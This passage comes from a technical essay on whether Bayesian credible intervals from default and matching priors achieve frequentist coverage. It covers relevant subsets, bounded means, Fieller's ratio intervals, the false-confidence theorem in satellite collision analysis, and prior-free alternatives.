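or if this conditional coverage is at most γ − ε for every θ. The inequality has to hold at every θ, so that someone who sees the data but doesn't know θ can tell that the stated level is wrong. Samples more than ½ apart are a relevant subset for the interval between the observations. A bettor could profit from it, as from the other incoherent reports described earlier.

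The flat prior avoids the fault. Its posterior is uniform from the larger observation minus ½ to the smaller plus ½, a range of length 1 − r. The posterior probability that θ lies between the observations is r/(1 − r), or 1 when r exceeds ½, which equals the interval's coverage among samples with the same r. An investigator who wants a 50% interval can take the middle half of the posterior, which covers θ half the time at every r. Its average length is one third, the same as that of the interval between the observations.

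With a proper prior, credible intervals never have a relevant subset. If θ is drawn from the prior and the data from the model, the interval contains θ a fraction γ of the time within any set C of data sets, because its posterior probability is γ for every data set. Its coverage within C therefore cannot be at least γ + ε at every θ, or at most γ − ε at every θ, for any ε > 0, as a relevant subset would require.

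This proof fails for improper priors, even those that match exactly. With two observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the prior 1/σ gives a 50% posterior probability that μ lies between them, and the interval between them also has exactly 50% coverage. But Lawrence Brown showed in 1967 that such intervals have relevant subsets. Among samples whose mean is no further from zero than 1.207 times the distance between the observations, coverage is at least two thirds for every μ and σ. This error is conservative, and G. K. Robinson proved in 1976 that these intervals have no relevant subset in which coverage is too low.

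Frequentists can also repair the uniform example without a prior, by reporting coverage among samples with the observed r. The statistic r is ancillary, meaning that its distribution does not depend on θ. Bayarri and Berger consider these conditional reports fully frequentist and clearly better than unconditional ones. They point out that in more complicated problems a suitable statistic to condition on can be hard to find, whereas a posterior conditions on the data automatically.

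Requiring short intervals does not help and can make the problem worse. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, warns of this when the precision of the data varies. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an investigator uses an instrument with standard error 1 or 10. Margins of 1.96 and 19.6 give 95% coverage with each instrument. If she requires only that coverage average 95% over the toss, the intervals with the shortest average length have margins of 2.72 and 16.8. Coverage is then 99.4% with the good instrument and 90.6% with the bad one, even though she knows which one she used. In the uniform problem, some standard optimality criteria cannot be met. Chatterjee and Chattopadhyay (1994), in *On the nonexistence of certain optimal confidence sets for the rectangular problem*, show that no interval is uniformly most accurate among the unbiased ones, or among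 those that respect the problem's symmetry.

DiCiccio and colleagues found that in regular models, first-order matching priors, which solve Peers's equation, give one-sided bounds with coverage errors of order 1/n even among samples with the same ancillary statistic. Second-order conditional accuracy requires an extra condition. When the scale σ of a Cauchy distribution is of interest, 1/σ times any smooth positive function of the location is second-order matching over all samples, but only 1/σ itself is second-order matching within each configuration of the data. DiCiccio and colleagues conclude that second-order matching is too stringent to be useful in practice. Their result can also be seen as useful, because it gives a reason to choose 1/σ from the large class of priors that are second-order matching over all samples.

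### A mean that cannot be negative

Suppose θ cannot be negative and a measurement with standard error 1 gives x = −2. The usual 95% interval is then effectively empty, because it contains only negative values. If θ is zero, 2.5% of experiments give an empty interval. The procedure still has 95% coverage, but anyone who gets an empty interval knows that it does not contain θ.

A flat prior on θ ≥ 0 gives a normal posterior centred at −2 and cut off at zero. Its 95% upper limit u solves

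1 − Φ(u + 2) = 0.05 × [1 − Φ(2)],

which gives u = 1.05. This limit is never empty, and its coverage is at least 95% at every θ.

Wasserman treats coverage as necessary but not sufficient, and the minimum length he proposed rules out empty intervals. He adds that subjective Bayesians have the same problem, because someone can follow all their rules and still produce an unacceptable answer. *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (Zhang, 2011) shows that coverage alone is a weak requirement. A statistician can ignore the data and still get exact 95% coverage by reporting the set of all possible values with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise.

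A method can meet requirements stronger than coverage without using a prior. In 1998 Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins published a method for physicists that ranks possible observations by a likelihood ratio. It has 95% coverage in this problem and never gives an empty interval. For x = −2 its upper limit is 0.62, which is tighter than the flat-prior limit. But x = −2 is an unlikely observation for every possible θ, and it hardly seems to justify such a precise conclusion.

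Fraser's objection to the flat prior concerns lower bounds, which matter to a physicist who wants to know whether a signal exists. The table gives the coverage of each one-sided 95% bound from the truncated posterior.

| True θ | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 93% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 94.6% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 95.0% |

When θ = 0, every lower bound wrongly implies a signal, so the bound's coverage there is zero. Robert (2011), in *Discussion of “Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?”*, replies that he is happy to see the Bayesian "coverage" start at 1 at the boundary, but the curve he refers to gives the posterior probability that θ exceeds each value.

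Bayarri and Berger have a better answer, though they give it for a binomial proportion. They say that if one value has special scientific importance, the investigator should test it rather than rely on an interval. A Bayesian test would give θ = 0 a positive prior probability. This seems right for a search for new particles, but it means that the flat prior is suitable for setting an upper limit on a signal, not for claiming to have discovered one.

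### Fraser's charge of approximate confidence

Fraser argues that a posterior from a default prior is a quick approximation to a confidence statement. For a location model with a flat prior, the two agree exactly. Where they differ, he considers the posterior to be in error. He distinguishes cases by how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate. The worst case is at the boundary, where the error need not shrink at all.

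His second case is a curved parameter. Let two observations be normal with means θ₁ and θ₂ and variance 1, and let the parameter of interest be ρ = √(θ₁² + θ₂²), the distance of the pair of means from the origin. This is Stein's sum-of-squares problem with two means instead of a hundred. Noise at right angles to the true direction always increases the observed distance, by about 1/(2ρ) on average. A flat prior on the two means adds roughly the same amount again, so the posterior for ρ is centred about 1/ρ too high. A lower bound with posterior probability γ therefore has coverage of about

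Φ(z_γ − 1/ρ).

At ρ = 5, the 50% lower bound is right about 42% of the time and the 95% bound about 93%. Since ρ is measured in standard errors, it grows like √n, and the coverage error shrinks like 1/√n.

The prior flat in ρ that repaired Stein's example also removes the leading error here. But Fraser makes a broader point in his *Rejoinder to “Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?”* (2011). He calls any single distribution for several parameters "inherently a contradiction", because curvature in the parameter of interest moves the posterior and the confidence answer in opposite directions. He applies this to joint fiducial and confidence distributions as well as to posteriors. Statisticians who use a different matching prior for each parameter have already conceded the point, but it remains an unanswered objection to publishing a joint posterior for others to use.

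In the third case, the estimate of a single parameter θ is normal with a variance that changes slightly with θ, such as 1 + γθ²/(2n) for a constant γ. No prior can match all the confidence bounds to second order unless it depends on the data or on the level of the bound. Fraser calls this "a stunning revelation", though Welch and Peers had found the same obstacle in 1963. The practical effect is small. With γ = 1 and n = 20, Fraser's formula implies that the 95% lower bound from the Jeffreys prior has coverage of about 95.2%.

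Fraser also denies that the result is a probability. Bayes' theorem combines a prior distribution for θ with a distribution for the data given θ to produce a posterior distribution for θ. He argues that if the prior is a mathematical convenience, the theorem guarantees nothing about the posterior. He calls it "misrepresentation" to present the posterior as a probability when it fails even as approximate confidence.

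Robert rejects coverage as the standard. He says a credible interval is correct relative to its own posterior and is not meant to achieve coverage, and he considers the agreement in location models "a coincidence on which one should not build sand castles". This defence requires a reason other than coverage to accept the prior, and a statistician who chose the prior for its coverage has none. She can still accept most of what Fraser says and reply that her approximation is good in the problems where she uses it, which she can check.

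### The ratio of two means

In some problems no prior can achieve the nominal coverage, and neither can any other method that always gives a finite interval. In *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved that no confidence interval has both positive guaranteed coverage and finite expected length for a class of models that includes most regressions with measurement error in the explanatory variables. Estimating the ratio of two normal means is a simple example.

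Let x₁ and x₂ be normal with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variance 1, and let θ = μ₁/μ₂. If μ₁ stays at 3 while μ₂ shrinks towards zero, θ grows without limit, but the distribution of the data hardly changes, because x₂ has almost the same distribution with a mean of 0.001 as with a mean of zero. So if an interval for θ has 95% coverage at every ratio, then at μ₂ = 0 it must reach beyond any given number with probability at least 95%. It is therefore infinitely long with probability at least 95%. Any set of data that has positive probability under one pair of means has positive probability under every other pair, so the interval is infinitely long with positive probability whatever the means are.

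*Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model* (2019) extends the conclusion to a model that meta-analysts use to correct for unpublished studies. In this model, every confidence set for the average effect or for the variation between studies has a positive probability of being infinitely long.

The classical solution for a ratio, due to Edgar Fieller, accepts this. It includes every θ for which

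|x₁ − θx₂| ≤ 1.96 √(1 + θ²),

and has exactly 95% coverage. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4 it gives an ordinary interval, from 0.25 to 1.73. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 it gives every ratio above 0.66 together with every ratio below −2.77, because the data do not settle the sign of the denominator. When both observations are close to zero it includes every number. A "95%" set that includes every number is certain to be right, so these data form a relevant subset.

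Ghosh's favourable report on default priors needs a second look. He describes the problem as one where frequentists have not agreed on a best method, and says that an objective prior gives a credible interval that meets the target coverage even in small or moderate samples. The prior is proportional to 1/(1 + θ²) when the other parameter is φ = μ₂√(1 + θ²), the signed distance of the point (μ₁, μ₂) from the origin. But he supports this claim with the large-sample matching equation, which the prior solves to second order.

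The equation cannot guarantee coverage in small samples, and the theorem rules out any such guarantee. The posterior for θ is a proper distribution on the real line, so every equal-tailed interval is finite, and by the theorem its guaranteed coverage is zero. Coverage fails when the denominator, μ₂, is close to zero. If μ₁ is many standard errors from zero, the 95% interval has coverage of about 97% at μ₂ = 1 and 95% at μ₂ = 0.5, but 67% at μ₂ = 0.1. When μ₂ is within about 0.06 of zero, the interval never contains the true ratio. Ghosh's statement is therefore not true of the problem as a whole, though it may well hold when the denominator is clearly different from zero, as it is in many applications.

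This problem comes from insisting on a finite interval for a ratio that the data may not bound, not from the prior. The prior is uniform over the direction of the line from the origin to the pair of means. If the analyst reports the directions with the highest posterior density and then translates them into ratios, the resulting set can be unbounded like Fieller's, and its coverage stays near 90% even as both means approach zero.

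### False confidence

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, prove that for any continuous posterior there are false claims to which it almost always gives high probability. For a fixed true value of θ, one such claim is that θ lies outside a tiny neighbourhood of that value. Because the posterior has a density, it puts very little probability on a small enough neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood can be chosen to give this false claim, say, 99% probability in 99% of data sets.

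Nobody would normally make such a claim, since it requires knowing the true value. Satellite operators, however, have to assess a claim of just this shape. Two objects collide if their distance at closest approach is below some small radius, perhaps 10 metres, and the operator wants the probability that they will miss each other. Suppose the tracking error has standard deviation σ in each of two directions and the prior is flat. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the posterior probability of a collision is only

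1 − exp(−10²/(2σ²)),

which is 0.5% when σ is 100 metres and 0.005% when σ is a kilometre. Worse tracking makes the encounter look safer.

Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold for this probability detects collisions with consistent reliability. Suppose an operator moves the satellite whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. She would detect 98% of direct hits if the error were 100 metres, but none if it were a kilometre, because the probability could then never reach her threshold.

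Exact matching does not prevent the highest possible collision probabilities from falling as the tracking gets worse, since this happens under the flat prior, which has exact coverage for each coordinate of the displacement. A prior flat in distance does better, raising these maximums to about 8% and 0.8%, but they still fall with worse tracking. Matching guarantees the accuracy of a posterior's quantiles but guarantees nothing about the probability it gives to a small region fixed in advance.

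A Bayesian can answer that 0.005% is the right number if the prior is right. Very few encounters with such poor tracking would then be collisions, and an operator who ignored them all would seldom lose a satellite. That answer depends on how often objects pass at each distance, so it is a good answer for someone with data on traffic in orbit, but not for someone who chose a flat prior for its coverage.

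Balch and colleagues recommend moving the satellite unless a confidence region for the displacement excludes a collision. With a 95% region, this rule detects at least 95% of collisions whatever the tracking error, but it also has a high rate of false alarms. When the error is a kilometre, the rule would require a manoeuvre in about 87% of encounters in which the objects would have missed each other by a kilometre. The choice between this rule and one based on the posterior depends on the costs of fuel and of a lost satellite, and neither coverage nor the posterior accounts for those costs.

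### Matching numbers and testing claims

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that numerical agreement between Bayesian and frequentist results settles very little. In her blog post *Irony and Bad Faith*, she discusses Bayesians who give up "spiked" priors, which put positive probability on a single value such as zero and can conflict sharply with frequentist tests. Suppose 10,000 observations with variance 1 have a mean 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided P-value of 5%. A prior that puts half its mass on zero and spreads the rest as N(0, 1) gives zero a posterior probability of 94%. A flat prior gives a 95% interval that just reaches zero, in agreement with the test.

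Mayo objects that agreement between Bayesian and frequentist results is no evidence that the Bayesian number is a rational degree of belief, or that it measures how well the data have tested a claim. On her account, data support a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Frequentists get this information from the sampling distribution, whereas default Bayesians, she notes, change the prior with the model, which introduces incoherence. She also asks why Berger calls some vague priors "terrible". A subjectivist could not object to them if they really were someone's beliefs, so Berger seems to be relying on some other standard.

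Berger could reply that he judges priors by their frequentist performance. For a one-sided claim, a matching posterior also supplies a P-value, which is the kind of error probability Mayo wants. If a normal estimate of θ is 2 with standard error 1, the flat prior gives θ > 0 a probability of 97.7%, and the P-value for testing θ ≤ 0 is the remaining 2.3%. Someone who has verified this match can justify the inference by the test's error rate and treat the prior as a means of calculation.

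The false-confidence theorem shows where her objection has force. From the same observation, the flat prior gives a probability of 99.9% to the claim that θ is more than 0.01 from zero. It would give at least 99.2% whatever the data were, even if θ were exactly zero, so the data have not tested the claim. The posterior assigns probabilities to both well-tested and untested claims, and the probabilities alone don't show which are which. A user who relies on matching therefore has to know which claims the matching covers.

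### What a prior adds to methods without one

If coverage is the goal, a frequentist may ask why anyone should use a prior at all. For the engineer with five waiting times totalling ten hours, the matching prior gave a 95% upper bound of 0.92 failures per hour. She can get the same bound without a prior, because the true rate times the total waiting time has a known gamma distribution. Calculating the bound at every confidence level gives a confidence distribution, a function whose quantiles are all confidence bounds. Kesar Singh and Minge Xie complain in their *Discussion of “Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?”* (2012) that statisticians have often misread the confidence distribution as Fisher's fiducial distribution.

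The bootstrap is more general. It simulates new data sets from an estimate of the model and uses the variation among them to measure the error of the estimate. In small samples, the bound can depend heavily on how the simulations are used. If the engineer takes the 95% quantile of the simulated rates as her upper bound, she gets 1.27 per hour, and such bounds exceed the true rate 99.5% of the time. If she uses the simulated ratios of estimated to true rate, she gets 0.92 again. For the ratio of two means, *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) describes Hwang's bootstrap version of Fieller's method, which can also give unbounded sets. The paper shows that Hwang's method makes an assumption about the shape of the joint distribution of the sample means, although it appears to make no distributional assumptions.

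Likelihood methods come as close to nominal coverage as matching priors do. DiCiccio and colleagues note that subtracting the mean of the signed root statistic reduces its one-sided errors to order 1/n, the same order as under a first-order matching prior. In Staicu and Reid's logistic regression, the matching prior and a likelihood approximation gave intervals that differed only in the third decimal place.

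For estimating an unknown distribution function, the simple frequentist method is clearly better than the standard Bayesian approach, a Dirichlet process prior. With 100 observations, a band of ±0.136 around the observed proportions contains the whole true function at least 95% of the time, whatever that function is. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, reports that the guaranteed coverage of the Dirichlet process posterior bands is in general zero.

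Prior-free methods also have drawbacks. Zhang considers a parameter θ that is either 0 or 1, with an observation y distributed as N(0, 100) if θ = 0 and N(1, 0.01) if θ = 1. The equal-tailed 95% confidence region includes 0 whenever y is within 19.6 of zero, and includes 1 whenever y is within 0.196 of one. If θ = 1, the region contains both values 95% of the time and so does not distinguish between them. Yet an observation of y = 1 is about 100 times as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 0, and equal prior probabilities would give θ = 1 a posterior probability of 99%.

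The region wastes information because it tests each value of θ separately, without comparing how well different values explain the data. A frequentist can fix this by excluding 0 when y is within 0.196 of 1, and otherwise including it when y is within about 21 of 0, to make up the lost coverage. But she has to notice the problem and design the repair, whereas Bayes' theorem makes the comparison automatically, just as it used the distance between the two uniform observations.

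A prior also makes it easy to compute intervals for complicated functions of several unknowns, such as Mossman's probability of disease. But the examples of the curved parameter and the ratio of means show that the coverage of each such interval still needs to be checked. If an analyst has to simulate coverage in every new problem, the Bayesian calculation saves less work than it appears to.

When a prior contains real information, no confidence distribution or likelihood approximation can replace it. Fraser would report that information alongside the confidence statement and let users combine them. Wasserman would let it affect the length of a region but not its validity. To predict a new observation, he adds each candidate value z to the data, computes the Bayesian predictive density at every observation, and keeps z unless its density ranks among the lowest 5%. The exchangeability argument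 used in conformal prediction shows that the resulting region has 95% coverage even if the prior and the model are wrong.

The guarantee is useful only with enough data. With n observations, the lowest possible rank is 1/(n + 1), so a 95% region cannot exclude any value until n reaches 20. Wasserman illustrates the method with two observations and draws a bounded region, because his formula leaves the candidate out of its own ranking. The exchangeability argument shows that such a region contains the new observation only two thirds of the time. A person who trusts her prior would get a useful prediction from those two observations, but without the guarantee.
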